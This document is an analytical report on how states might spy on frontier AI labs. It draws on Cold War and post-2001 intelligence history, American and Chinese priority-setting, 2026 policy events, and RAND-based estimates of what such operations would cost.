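### The Soviet shopping list

Soviet leaders began their campaign of the 1970s because they knew their industry was falling behind, by more than a decade in computers and microelectronics, rather than in response to a single shock like Hiroshima. In 1970 they created Directorate T, a new KGB unit, to collect foreign science and technology. Gus Weiss, a White House official who later helped plan the American response, described the campaign in *The Farewell Dossier* (1996). He recalled that about a third of a 100-strong Soviet agricultural delegation were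 known or suspected intelligence officers, and that one visitor to Boeing had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, describes how Soviet weapons designers requested Western equipment and documents. The Military Industrial Commission, or VPK, approved the requests, set a maximum price for each and passed them to the KGB, the GRU and other collectors. *Pentagon Sheds Light on How West's Technology Ends Up in Soviet Weapons*, a press report from the time, likened the VPK to a mail-order catalogue for generals. According to the 1985 report, the Soviets allotted over 200,000 roubles (about $560,000) for research documents on American missile defence, and more than 1.25 million roubles (over $3.5 million) for a Mark 46 torpedo. Requests often named the company that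 had the item. Among the 100 largest American defence contractors, General Electric was named most often, followed by Boeing and Lockheed.

By the early 1980s the VPK was issuing more than 3,500 requests a year, backed by a fund of about half a billion roubles. The Pentagon put the fund's purchasing power at $1.4 billion in 1980 dollars, or more than $5 billion at today's prices. Directorate T had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. The GRU had another 1,500 or so abroad, all of whom collected technology as part of their job. Aschenbrenner's "billions of dollars, thousands of people" therefore has a precedent, and the Soviets reached that scale without believing that any single technology would be decisive. But their money covered the needs of 12 industries and paid for a great deal of hardware, and no known programme has spent that much spying on a handful of companies.

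The Pentagon said the collectors filled about a third of the list each year, wholly or in part, while Weiss wrote that Directorate T's field officers, known as Line X, had met two-thirds to three-quarters of their requirements. The two figures may be compatible, because the Pentagon counted all collectors' results year by year, with unfilled requests staying on the list, while Weiss described the KGB's record over a longer period. The number of requests grew by about 15% a year, so the campaign expanded steadily, without a sudden jump.

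Most of the documents the Soviets acquired didn't require spies. They acquired about 100,000 a year, of which some 90% were unclassified, including NASA studies and conference papers. But Soviet intelligence and its East European partners had a hand in about 90% of the acquisitions that Moscow judged most significant. One of their sources was William Bell, a radar specialist at the American company Hughes Aircraft, who worked for Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981. The Pentagon estimated that Bell's material advanced Soviet radar by about five years. It also thought that East European services were often more successful than Soviet ones, partly because people saw them as less of a threat. An AI lab that watches only for China's own officers could similarly overlook services that work with China.

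The Soviets gained a lot on particular projects. By their own estimate, documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved them about five years of development and over a thousand person-years of research. The gain across the economy was less impressive. A US intelligence estimate in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* put Soviet technology for future weapons still about five years behind the West's, and up to 15 years behind America's in some important areas of computing. According to the same estimate, the Soviets had narrowed the gap in nearly every key technology, so they might have been further behind without the spying.

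The collection may not have paid for itself. Soviet ministries counted research savings of about 1.4 billion roubles from 1976 to 1980, while the fund for collection was about half a billion roubles a year, or 2.5 billion over the same period. The comparison is rough because the fund was a ceiling on spending and the savings covered only some of the acquisitions. The Pentagon published these numbers while arguing for tighter export controls, so it had a strong reason to stress how much the Soviets were getting.

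American officials knew very little about the campaign for its first decade. When Weiss and a few others who suspected it asked the intelligence agencies to investigate, the agencies replied that there was "no evidence" and "no requirements". The evidence came in 1981 from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who assessed the material Line X collected. He gave 4,000 documents to French intelligence, which called him Farewell and shared the documents with Washington. They identified more than 200 Line X officers abroad and contained more than 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. Western governments then expelled or exposed about 200 officers and sources, and Line X's work in Europe collapsed. The CIA also used the list of unfilled requests to supply the Soviets with faulty goods, including computer chips and turbines for a gas pipeline. Weiss called this a great success, but he was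 not a neutral judge because he had proposed it.

If a foreign service has a similar list for AI, naming particular labs and methods, the public could easily go ten years without hearing of it. The Soviet case also shows how outsiders might find out, since a list that large involves thousands of people, and one of them may defect.

### American intelligence after September 11

In August 2013 The Washington Post published parts of the secret American intelligence budget, which the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The leaked budget is the best public record of how a sudden shock changes a spy service's spending. The agencies had asked for $52.6 billion for fiscal 2013, about twice the 2001 budget in constant dollars and 25% more than in 2006, according to the Post's story, reprinted in the Press Herald. Those ratios imply that spending rose by about 60% in the first five years after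 the September 11 attacks and more slowly after that. It peaked at $54.6 billion in 2011, according to The Tech's *Leaked document outlines US spending on intelligence* (2013).

Fighting terrorism was the first of the agencies' five stated missions, and one in four of their 107,035 staff worked on it. Pew Research Center's *U.S. spends over $16 billion annually on counter-terrorism* puts spending on this mission at $16.6 billion, or 31.6% of the total. Security Magazine gave $17.2 billion, which is probably the previous year's figure. The largest share, about $20 billion, went on warning leaders about critical events around the world, and $6.7 billion on stopping the spread of illicit weapons. The rest paid for counterintelligence and cyber operations.

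Twelve years after the September 11 attacks, and after the budget had doubled, the top priority took less than a third of the money, because an intelligence service has to keep watching everything else. If China's leaders made AI labs their top priority, the American experience suggests that the labs would still get a minority of the budget, and that much of the increase in spending on them would be new money.

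American officials said the spending had achieved its main aim of preventing another catastrophic attack. That claim is untestable because nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without the spending. In the same budget, the agencies acknowledged five "critical" gaps in their knowledge of North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, so a decade of extra money had not enabled them to penetrate the hardest targets.

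September 11 was also an unusually strong trigger. Everyone had seen the attacks, and politicians risked nothing by voting for more intelligence money. An AI breakthrough inside a foreign lab might be visible only to specialists, who would first have to persuade their leaders that it mattered.

### The CIA's turn towards China

The CIA's later shift in focus to China is probably a better model of how an agency responds to a slow change. Soon after becoming director in 2021, William Burns ordered reviews of the agency's work, and in October the CIA (2021) announced a China Mission Center and a second centre for technology and other global issues. John Doyon, of an association of intelligence contractors and officials, told Defense One (2021) that China was replacing counterterrorism, which had been the top priority for 20 years.

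The CIA shifted money to its work on China fairly quickly. In January 2024 Burns wrote that the share of the agency's budget devoted to China had more than doubled in two years (The Washington Times, 2024). A year later, in KALW's *CIA Dir. Bill Burns on China, the Trump transition, and what's next* (2025), he said the agency had tripled its China budget, to about 20% of the total. If the total had stayed roughly flat, China would have started at about 7%. An opinion article in The Hill compared the new centre's growth with the counterterrorism surge after 2001, but found little evidence that Congress had given the CIA a bigger budget or more staff. Most of the money therefore probably came from other CIA work.

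*China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024) notes that in 2023 the Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, called China the agencies' "unparalleled priority". Even so, China took only about a fifth of the CIA's budget.

Public evidence does not appear to show that human sources grew in line with spending. A former official told Stars and Stripes (2025) that the CIA's recruitment of new agents had fallen by a double-digit percentage since 2019. Burns's successor, John Ratcliffe, told Congress in March 2025 that collection against China had been lacking, mainly from human sources, according to The Washington Times (2025). The agency has since tried advertising. The Washington Times (2026) reported that two recruitment videos drew 82 million views within a month, but it is not known whether any Chinese official or soldier came forward as a result.

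This evidence has weaknesses. The recruitment figure comes from one unnamed person and covers every country, and Ratcliffe was criticising his predecessor. China's officials are much harder to approach than employees of an American company who list their jobs on LinkedIn. Even so, the CIA has more money and experience than almost any other service, and tripling its spending on a target did not quickly solve the problem of getting people inside it.

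Ratcliffe's team kept China as the top priority and put more emphasis on technology. His deputy, Michael Ellis, said in Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025) that the aim was to help American companies keep a decisive lead in fields such as AI and chips.

### How the four cases compare

| Case | What set it off | Speed | Size | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
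| Soviet atomic espionage | Reports from Britain in 1941; Hiroshima for the crash programme | Sources built up over four years; crash programme within two weeks | Cost of the spying unknown; several hundred thousand people in the bomb programme | At least 12 to 18 months |
| Soviet technology collection | Worry about falling behind, by 1970 | Requests grew about 15% a year | Half a billion roubles a year; about 1,000 officers in Directorate T | Up to five years on some projects, but still behind overall |
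| US counterterrorism | The attacks of September 11, 2001 | Total intelligence spending up about 60% in five years | $16.6 billion in 2013, just under a third of the budget | No second catastrophic attack, for uncertain reasons |
| CIA on China | A review in 2021, with no single shock | China's share of the budget more than doubled in two years | About 20% of the CIA's budget by 2025 | Unclear; human sources still weak |

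Aschenbrenner's picture of a sudden awakening fits Hiroshima and September 11, public catastrophes that no leader could explain away. When a threat grew slowly, governments still moved a lot of money, but they did it over years, and outsiders could have seen few signs of it at the time. AGI could arrive either way. An AI that disabled a country's power grid might awaken governments as suddenly as Hiroshima did, while a run of steadily better models probably wouldn't.

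The atomic case also shows that spies can act before their leaders are convinced. Soviet intelligence was already pressing its officers for atomic sources while Stalin was giving Kurchatov only a small laboratory. A service can raise a target's priority because its own officers find it interesting, or because a volunteer offers valuable information. China's intelligence services could therefore take AI much more seriously than the Politburo does, or than Xi Jinping's public statements suggest.

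These four cases are a small sample, and all of them are famous. Spy agencies have surely also put much effort into technologies that turned out not to matter and spying that produced nothing, but historians write less about those. The average return on a large espionage effort is therefore likely to be lower than the atomic case suggests.

### Measuring the gain in East Germany

Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson studied the question more systematically in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020). They used entries from 1970 to 1989 in a database where East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi, recorded the information its informants sent. They matched each piece of information to the relevant industries, then asked whether East German industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with the same industries in West Germany. They measured catching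 up by total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

The industries that received more stolen information caught up faster. In a 2017 version of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson estimated that by the end of the Cold War the average productivity gap with West Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without the spying. Most of the benefit came from a relatively small number of high-quality items, and the effect was strongest in industries that were already close to the West German level.

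Those last two results are the most relevant to AI. If a few excellent items provide most of the benefit, one well-placed researcher could be worth more to a foreign service than hundreds of junior recruits, and a campaign involving thousands of people would spend most of its money on material of little use. And if thieves gain most when they have already nearly caught up, Chinese labs would get far more from American secrets than a country with no serious AI industry. *AI 2027* made the same assumption about Russia.

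The study has limits. The Stasi may have targeted industries that the state was already trying hard to improve, in which case some of the catching up would have happened anyway. Glitz and Meyersson tested for this in several ways, but no test can rule it out entirely, and productivity in a planned economy is hard to measure. East German spies also shared a language, and often a family, with the people they spied on, which was a great advantage. The study covers ordinary industry over two decades, so it provides little evidence about a race in which a few months are supposed to be decisive.

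All that spying modestly improved the East German economy, but the economy had deeper problems, and industry was still far behind when the country collapsed.

### Know-how and model weights

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, argues that stealing the plans for advanced weapons no longer helps a country much because the weapons have become so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1900s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. To make them work together, engineers rely on tacit know-how, practical skill that they learn by doing and can't fully write down. Much of it is spread across whole organisations.

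Their first main case is Germany, which quickly built battleships to match Britain's new *Dreadnought* before the First World War. Their second is China, which struggled for years to build a rival to the American F-22 stealth fighter despite extensive cyber espionage, and had particular trouble with the engines. China has since fitted its J-20 fighter with engines of its own, so the need for know-how seems to delay a determined copier rather than stop it. The Pentagon's 1985 paper had already described the same problem with computer chips. Soviet factories had copied early American chips easily, down to the part numbers in one case, but the Pentagon expected copying to take longer and the gap to widen as chips grew more complex.

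Most of this argument doesn't apply to model weights. Someone who steals the blueprint for a jet engine still faces the long process of learning to manufacture it, but a stolen model is a finished product. It will perform as well for the thief as it did for the lab, even if the thief doesn't understand why it works. People already run models without that understanding every day when they download open ones that somebody else trained.

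Algorithmic secrets are more like the jet engine. A short description of a training method leaves out the failed experiments and the judgement about which of a hundred settings matter. Patel made a similar point when he told Aschenbrenner that stolen code wouldn't capture a researcher's intuition. A state that steals weights also gets one good model without the skills to build its successor. Soviet designers had the same problem with American chips for twenty years.

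A foreign service can get round the problem in two ways. The first is to get help from people who already have the skill, which makes them more valuable to the service. A researcher who is still inside a lab can answer questions over months, as Fuchs did when he supplied details that no single document contained, and one who moves to a rival takes the skill along. The second way has no precedent in the Cold War. A model that can do AI research could supply some of the missing know-how itself, by explaining how to train a successor or by doing the work. If labs automate their research, the tacit-knowledge argument will be weakest for the models that a rival would most want to steal.

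## Official priorities, budgets and reorganisations

The Soviet list of wanted technology became public because a KGB engineer leaked it. The American list is also secret, but the government publishes the procedure for drawing it up, so outsiders can work out how AI labs might reach the top and roughly how long that would take.

### How a subject rises on the American list

The list is called the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* describes it as perhaps the most important administrative tool in American intelligence. John Ratcliffe, who now runs the CIA, signed the framework's rules in January 2021 as Director of National Intelligence (DNI), the official who oversees the 18 American intelligence agencies. His version was still the latest listed in the Federation's index of directives in July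 2026.

Under the White House's *National Security Memorandum on The President's Intelligence Priorities* (2022), signed by Joe Biden, the deputy heads of the main national security departments meet at least every two years to update the President's intelligence priorities. If they disagree, their superiors review the list, and the President settles any remaining disputes. The office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) then works these priorities into a more detailed framework. Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, cabinet departments and agencies submit what they want to know, a senior specialist on each topic weighs the requests, and the DNI approves the result. An earlier version of the rules, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 204* (2007), describes a matrix that sets topics against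 countries and non-state groups, so AI could rank near the top for China and near the bottom for Brazil.

Suppose the President wants to know whether a Chinese lab has automated its own research. Every agency puts the same code on its collection requirements for that topic, so officials can see which spying serves which priority. The managers for each type of intelligence turn the priority into tasks for their people. The National Security Agency (NSA) might look for the lab's communications, while the CIA might look for an employee willing to talk. A board recommends how to divide the available collectors, and if two requests compete for the same one, the DNI decides between them.

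Priorities are tied more loosely to budgets. Ratcliffe's rules require priorities to "inform" the allocation of resources but do not give a top-ranked subject any fixed share. The DNI assembles the agencies' national budget each year and presents it to the President, and Congress then decides what to fund. Federal agencies start planning a budget well over a year before they can spend it. A subject that rose sharply on the list today would probably get reassigned officers first, and new money only a year or two later.

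Biden also gave the DNI an emergency power to raise any subject to Priority 1 for up to 180 days at a time, after consulting the national security adviser. AI labs could become a top US priority within hours, with no new budget and no public sign. Some foreign officials might find out, because the United States shares a version of the matrix with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

### How China sets tasks for its spies

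China publishes no comparable procedure for the MSS. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 puts intelligence work under the unified leadership of the central national security body, in practice a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping. The law also requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Outsiders do not know what the commission asks the MSS to collect, or how often those requests change.

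China's five-year plans are the nearest public substitute for a list of the priorities of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), since they name the technologies the state wants. The plan for 2021 to 2025 listed AI first among its frontier fields. Spies who want to please their superiors have good reason to follow such a plan. But the plan also covered quantum computing, chips and biotechnology, and it doesn't show how the MSS ranks an American lab against the Taiwanese armed forces or Chinese dissidents abroad.

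The MSS is also partly decentralised. American prosecutors have tied several cases to its provincial branches, which have their own officers and often their own local industries to help. If these branches have some choice of target, the effort against AI labs could grow as their officers pursue whatever earns them credit. There might then be no single decision in Beijing for a defector to reveal.

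### Two presidents' orders on AI

Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024. Its stated policies included protecting American AI from "foreign intelligence threats to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities", according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Releases Memorandum on Advancing US Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The White House announced in an accompanying summary that rivals' operations against the American AI sector were now a top-tier priority for intelligence collection.

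The order itself, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was more cautious. It gave officials 90 days to review the priorities and recommend changes that would help identify foreign spying on American AI and related industries such as chips. The deadline was 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office. It is not public whether the incoming officials adopted any recommendations.

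Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2024 memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" it along with its associated guidance. This doesn't prove that foreign spying on American labs has become a lower priority, because the framework that ranks intelligence priorities is a separate, classified document.

In his order, Trump told the DNI to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI itself, whereas Biden wanted the agencies to watch foreign spies who were after American AI. Trump's instruction covers chips, data centres, models, applications and other countries' AI policies, so a frontier lab is only one of many possible targets. It does not rank this work against other priorities or provide money for it, though a classified annex that Trump also ordered might do either.

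Most of the memorandum is about getting commercial AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies quickly. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first under Biden to putting adoption first. Trump never mentioned AGI or superintelligence. He called AI "among the most transformative technologies to national security" and promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage", which sounds much like recognition of AGI's importance, but an army that wanted better software for planning and targeting could have used the same words.

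American intelligence agencies had raised AI's profile a few months earlier, when they called it a "defining technology for the 21st century" in their annual threat assessment of March 2026 and named China as the most capable competitor, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In October the DNI, Jay Clayton, also took over the White House's AI portfolio, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Clayton, who approves the intelligence priorities, now also leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. That should make it easier for AI to rise on the list of priorities, though he may also spend much of the week on matters unrelated to intelligence.

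### What former officials told Congress

Two congressional hearings in the summer of 2026 dealt with Chinese spying on American AI. In June, the House Select Committee on China heard from witnesses including David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reported that some witnesses said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others warned against broad anti-China measures. *US warns China stealing AI secrets* (IANS, 2026) reported that lawmakers described a campaign combining espionage, hacking and commercial investment.

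The House Intelligence Committee held the second hearing on 21 July, on threats to the United States 25 years after September 11. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, stated the forecast most directly. He told the committee that "if you're [China's Ministry of State Security] today, you're looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Cilluffo was reasoning about what a sensible Chinese service would do, as Aschenbrenner had two years earlier, and publicly cited no intercepted order or captured spy.

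On the American side, H.R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser in his first term, said that counterintelligence had lagged far behind the threat because the long campaign against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people inside American companies. When an agency concentrates on one subject, it can neglect an unrelated one for decades. If American agencies now make foreign AI a top priority, they could neglect something else in the same way.

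The government protects quantum research from foreign spies more systematically than it protects AI. Recent executive orders gave the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific duties to protect quantum research. Defense One found no equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI, although Trump ordered agencies in June to offer willing labs help with their security. The difference suggests that the government doesn't consider AI labs' secrets the most important in the country. Bureaucratic timing might also explain it, since the NSA has long had a specific worry about quantum computers, that one could break current encryption.

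### The CIA names its targets, and China replies

On 8 September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said publicly that the United States was expanding its espionage against China to companies in fields such as AI, chips and biotechnology. American officials rarely discuss such espionage openly. No other public statement by a serving official from any country comes as close to naming AI companies as targets.

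According to Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China to prove its relevance* (2026), Ellis reasons that what Chinese companies know counts as intelligence because the competition between the two countries is economic. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and was attacking Ellis, but its summary fits what he had said in 2025 about helping American companies keep their lead. His reasoning is in tension with Biden's October 2022 order, which let agencies intercept foreign trade secrets to protect national security, but not to give American companies a commercial advantage. The two purposes are very hard to separate with AI, because a Chinese lab's training method that might matter to the Pentagon would certainly matter to OpenAI.

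Three days later, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of "bandit logic" and demanded an end to all espionage against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China slams US espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). The ministry threatened to use the Counter-Espionage Law and said that Chinese breakthroughs belonged to the researchers and companies who had made them. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) noted that the timing was awkward for both governments because their leaders were due to meet.

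China's commerce ministry complained about trade rules, intellectual property and fair competition. It didn't describe AI as a weapon or as a secret vital to China's survival. This is weak evidence that the Chinese government thinks of AI as an industry, since a commerce ministry would use commercial language anyway.

Some of the Chinese criticism has merit despite its tone. Global Times argued that the CIA needs new threats to justify its existence, so it will always find more subjects to treat as national security. Intelligence agencies do compete for money, and former officials who testify about spies often work for institutes or firms that benefit from the alarm. What agencies do, such as the CIA moving money into its work on China, therefore deserves more weight than what their leaders say in public. Global Times also repeated an MSS claim to have dealt the CIA's networks in China a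 "fatal blow". That claim is as self-interested as the American ones, though it is consistent with the CIA's complaints about its shortage of human sources.

*三问美国情报头子* (凤凰网, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, went further and called the Chinese spy threat an invention. It lists recent American accusations, including the FBI's seizure in June of 13 internet domains that it linked to online recruitment by Chinese intelligence, and says none came with solid evidence. That goes much too far, because American courts have convicted people of spying for China, some of whom pleaded guilty. A fairer criticism is that the Americans have published little about how the MSS ranks AI.

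### The reported Pentagon programmes

In October 2026 two newspapers reported that the Pentagon was building covert programmes of its own. The Washington Post, citing six unnamed people, described a plan for officers under nonofficial cover, spies who pose as businesspeople or other private citizens. They can't work from an embassy and have no diplomatic immunity if a foreign government arrests them. Xinhua's *Pentagon eyes deep-cover spy network targeting rivals* (2026) relayed the main details. Tom Rakusan, a former senior CIA official who now advises the deputy defence secretary, was overseeing the plan, which was not yet in operation.

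The next day Politico described a Technology Support Office meant to secretly sabotage foreign technology that might threaten American military superiority. The Pentagon had reportedly set it up in April by reorganising two classified programmes that had done similar work on a smaller scale since 2023 (Ma, 2026, *The Pentagon is reportedly ramping up economic warfare and espionage*).

The Pentagon denied both reports, telling the newspapers that their information was "simply not true" and that their sources were misinformed or deliberately misleading them. Six sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but a programme at the planning stage may never happen, and people who dislike a proposal often tell reporters it is more advanced than it is. The Post noted that the Pentagon has struggled to run deep-cover networks before and that the plan might overlap with the CIA's work.

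If the reports are right, the plan to have officers pose as executives suggests that the department expects the targeted companies to stay important for many years, because this is a slow and expensive way to get close to them. The sabotage office would also give some support to the MAIM theory, in which states threaten to disable each other's AI projects. But neither report describes AI labs as the main target or gives a budget. The sabotage programmes that Politico described began in 2023 and can be explained without any theory about AGI, since the CIA was already slipping faulty chips to the Soviets in the 1980s.

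### Precautions in China and statements elsewhere

China has started to protect its AI knowledge from foreign spies. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal how far China had got, or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. Such advice would be unusual for an ordinary industry, which suggests that Beijing sees these people's knowledge as a national asset.

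In October 2026 China then proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would restrict Chinese companies from deploying certain models overseas, but would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and websites. Under the theory that a lagging country shares its work and a leading one hides it, the controls suggest that China thinks it is catching up. But the exemptions suggest that it does not expect AGI soon. A government that did would worry more about its next open release than its last one, and the draft would only simplify the licensing of open-source exports.

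In October 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online, and warned people working on advanced technology that foreign states were interested in them. Vladimir Putin, a former intelligence officer, told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. His statement is close to the first claim in the forecast's chain, but leaders can say such things without committing much money, and Russia did not go on to build a frontier lab.

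Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed connects AI and intelligence in the United Arab Emirates. He is the national security adviser and has also chaired G42, the country's best-known AI company. The Emirates have mostly sought advanced AI by buying American chips and investing in American firms. For a small, rich state that Washington considers friendly, this is probably cheaper than spying, and a scandal over an infiltrated lab could put those purchases and investments at risk.

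### What the budgets can show

The American government publishes its total intelligence spending in two parts. In fiscal 2024 Congress provided $76.5 billion for the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA and most of the other agencies' national work, and $29.8 billion for the Military Intelligence Program, which mainly serves the armed forces. For fiscal 2026 the administration requested $115.5 billion for the two programs combined.

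Officials publish almost no breakdown of these totals, so there is no public figure for AI. They argue that a detailed breakdown would show foreign governments where to expect American spies. Even the leaked 2013 budget divided the money among five broad missions, none of which was a technology. Spending on AI would be hard to separate out even in a classified budget, because a CIA officer in Asia might spend one week on a chip factory and the next on a general, and an NSA system that intercepts a Chinese lab's messages also intercepts many other people's.

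A large programme against AI labs could easily go unnoticed in the total intelligence budget. The US national intelligence programme grew by $4.8 billion, from $71.7 billion in fiscal 2023 to $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024. Spending a billion dollars a year on foreign labs would be an enormous effort against so few targets, yet it would equal only about a fifth of that increase. After inflation, the 2024 figure was only about 8% higher than the agencies' request for 2013, so there has been no jump like the one after September 11. The United States therefore probably had not used new money to start an all-out intelligence effort on AI by 2024, though it could have funded one by cutting counterterrorism.

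China's spending is even harder to estimate. Its government publishes a figure for public security, which includes the police and other domestic services, but no budget for the MSS. Some of the money for the MSS's provincial branches may come from local governments. State companies and universities can also pay for foreign technology and expertise without an intelligence service appearing in the accounts. Any figure for Chinese spending on AI espionage is therefore a guess, and could be wrong by a factor of ten.

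### AGI or economic rivalry?

Most of this evidence fits an ordinary contest over valuable technology in which AI keeps getting more important. Ellis named AI together with chips and biotechnology. In his June order, Trump told the DNI to watch for foreign threats to "economic security, and strategic competitiveness" as well as to national security. At the July hearing, Ben Buchanan, formerly Biden's AI adviser, criticised the Trump administration for loosening restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Loosening them is hard to reconcile with recognition, because leaders who thought AGI was close and would decide the balance of power would be very reluctant to sell their main rival the hardware for building it.

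One recent remark suggests otherwise. In December 2026, discussing a businesswoman suspected of stealing Nvidia's secrets for China, Ratcliffe said he was glad the conversation was happening now, "as opposed to a year from now", according to Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang's Chinese Spy Ties* (2026). The New York Times connected the comment to the American lead in AI models. If the CIA director thinks one year could matter that much, he may have a short timeline in mind, but a single sentence is weak evidence.

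The questions foreign services give their sources would be better evidence. A service doing industrial spying wants designs, source code, prices and customer lists. One whose leaders expected AGI would also ask when the next training run starts, what the unreleased models can do, how much of the research AI now does, and who could shut that research down. Prosecutors sometimes publish a handler's instructions, so a few indictments could reveal more about what a state's leaders believe than their speeches do.

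A reorganisation would also be evidence that an agency was prioritising AGI, if it was narrow enough. The CIA created its China Mission Center and a separate centre for technology in general. A centre devoted to frontier AI alone would be a much stronger sign, especially if it took experienced officers away from Taiwan, Russia or terrorism, because moving them would leave other work undone, while adding AI to a list of priorities would not. An emergency request to Congress for intelligence money in a year without a war or an attack would also be a much stronger sign.

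The first visible signs that China was shifting its priorities to AGI would probably be in how it treated its own AI labs. Beijing can order more spying in secret, but outsiders would notice if Chinese companies stopped releasing model weights that millions of people download, and researchers abroad would notice if hundreds of their well-known Chinese colleagues were moved to secure sites. If China ended open releases just as its labs reached the frontier, put its best researchers under military-style security and accepted the lost sales, ordinary economic rivalry would not easily explain it. By December 2026 China had advised some researchers not to travel and had drafted export rules with generous exemptions for open models.

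## Estimates of what states might spend

No government publishes what it spends on spying on AI labs, but rough bounds are possible. Analysts can add up what an operation against a lab would cost, estimate how much of its budget a spy service would give to a handful of companies, or estimate what the stolen secrets would be worth to the state that took them. These methods rest on different assumptions, so similar results would be somewhat reassuring.

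### The cost of an operation

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attacks on AI labs into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels to study how labs could protect their methods. Each level's budget is the maximum for a single operation.

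| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, lone insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state services, on routine operations | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
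| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000, with skills years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion |

Lone insiders fall under OC3 because they have little money but a lot of access. An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service would be part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, since RAND's definitions of those levels include human intelligence specialists.

RAND drew up the levels in consultation with experts and describes them as thresholds on a continuum. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, of whom 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and only two were specialists in insider threats. The experts agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers could do than about weaker ones, and their opinions on human intelligence varied widely. The $1 billion figure is therefore an informed judgement about scale. RAND cited some public figures for state hacking,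 such as the $3.7 billion or more that the US Defense Department allotted to cyber operations in 2020, but these are annual budgets for whole forces. They show that a rich state could afford an OC5 operation, but not that one has ever cost $1 billion.

The figures are at least consistent with each other. If an OC5 operation lasts four years, 1,000 people and $1 billion work out at $250,000 per person per year, which would plausibly cover salaries, travel and equipment but not much else. RAND assumes that an OC5 attacker already has infrastructure and access built up over decades, and notes that one more attack costs such a state far less than the full cost of developing the capability. A country starting from nothing would have to spend much more than $1 billion.

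A steady effort against the labs might consist of ten OC4 operations a year, costing up to $100 million in total. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of that size annually, so this would take at most a tenth of each country's capacity. An all-out effort might consist of a separate OC5 operation against each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. This would employ 4,000 people and cost up to $4 billion over four years, or $1 billion a year.

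Aschenbrenner's estimate of "billions of dollars, thousands of people" is thus about the size of four OC5 operations. But by RAND's definition, even the most capable states run only a handful of such operations, so running four against AI companies would leave very little capacity for anything else. The four teams would probably also share tools and specialists, which would lower the cost.

### A share of the intelligence budget

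The best published totals for intelligence budgets come from the United States. For fiscal 2027, the Director of National Intelligence requested $81.9 billion for national intelligence programmes, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, requested another $50 billion for military intelligence in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*.

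| Share | Of the national request | Of both requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.8 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 5% | $4.1 billion | $6.6 billion |
| 10% | $8.2 billion | $13.2 billion |

A service that spent 10% of its budget spying on a few AI companies would be treating them as almost equal to several countries' nuclear programmes combined. Efforts to stop the spread of illicit weapons, which included watching those programmes, took about 13% of the leaked 2013 budget. That is a better comparison than counterterrorism or China, which have taken larger shares but cover much broader targets. Counterterrorism took just under a third of the 2013 budget and covered hundreds of groups around the world. China takes about a fifth of the CIA's budget, and that money has to cover an army, a ruling party and an economy.

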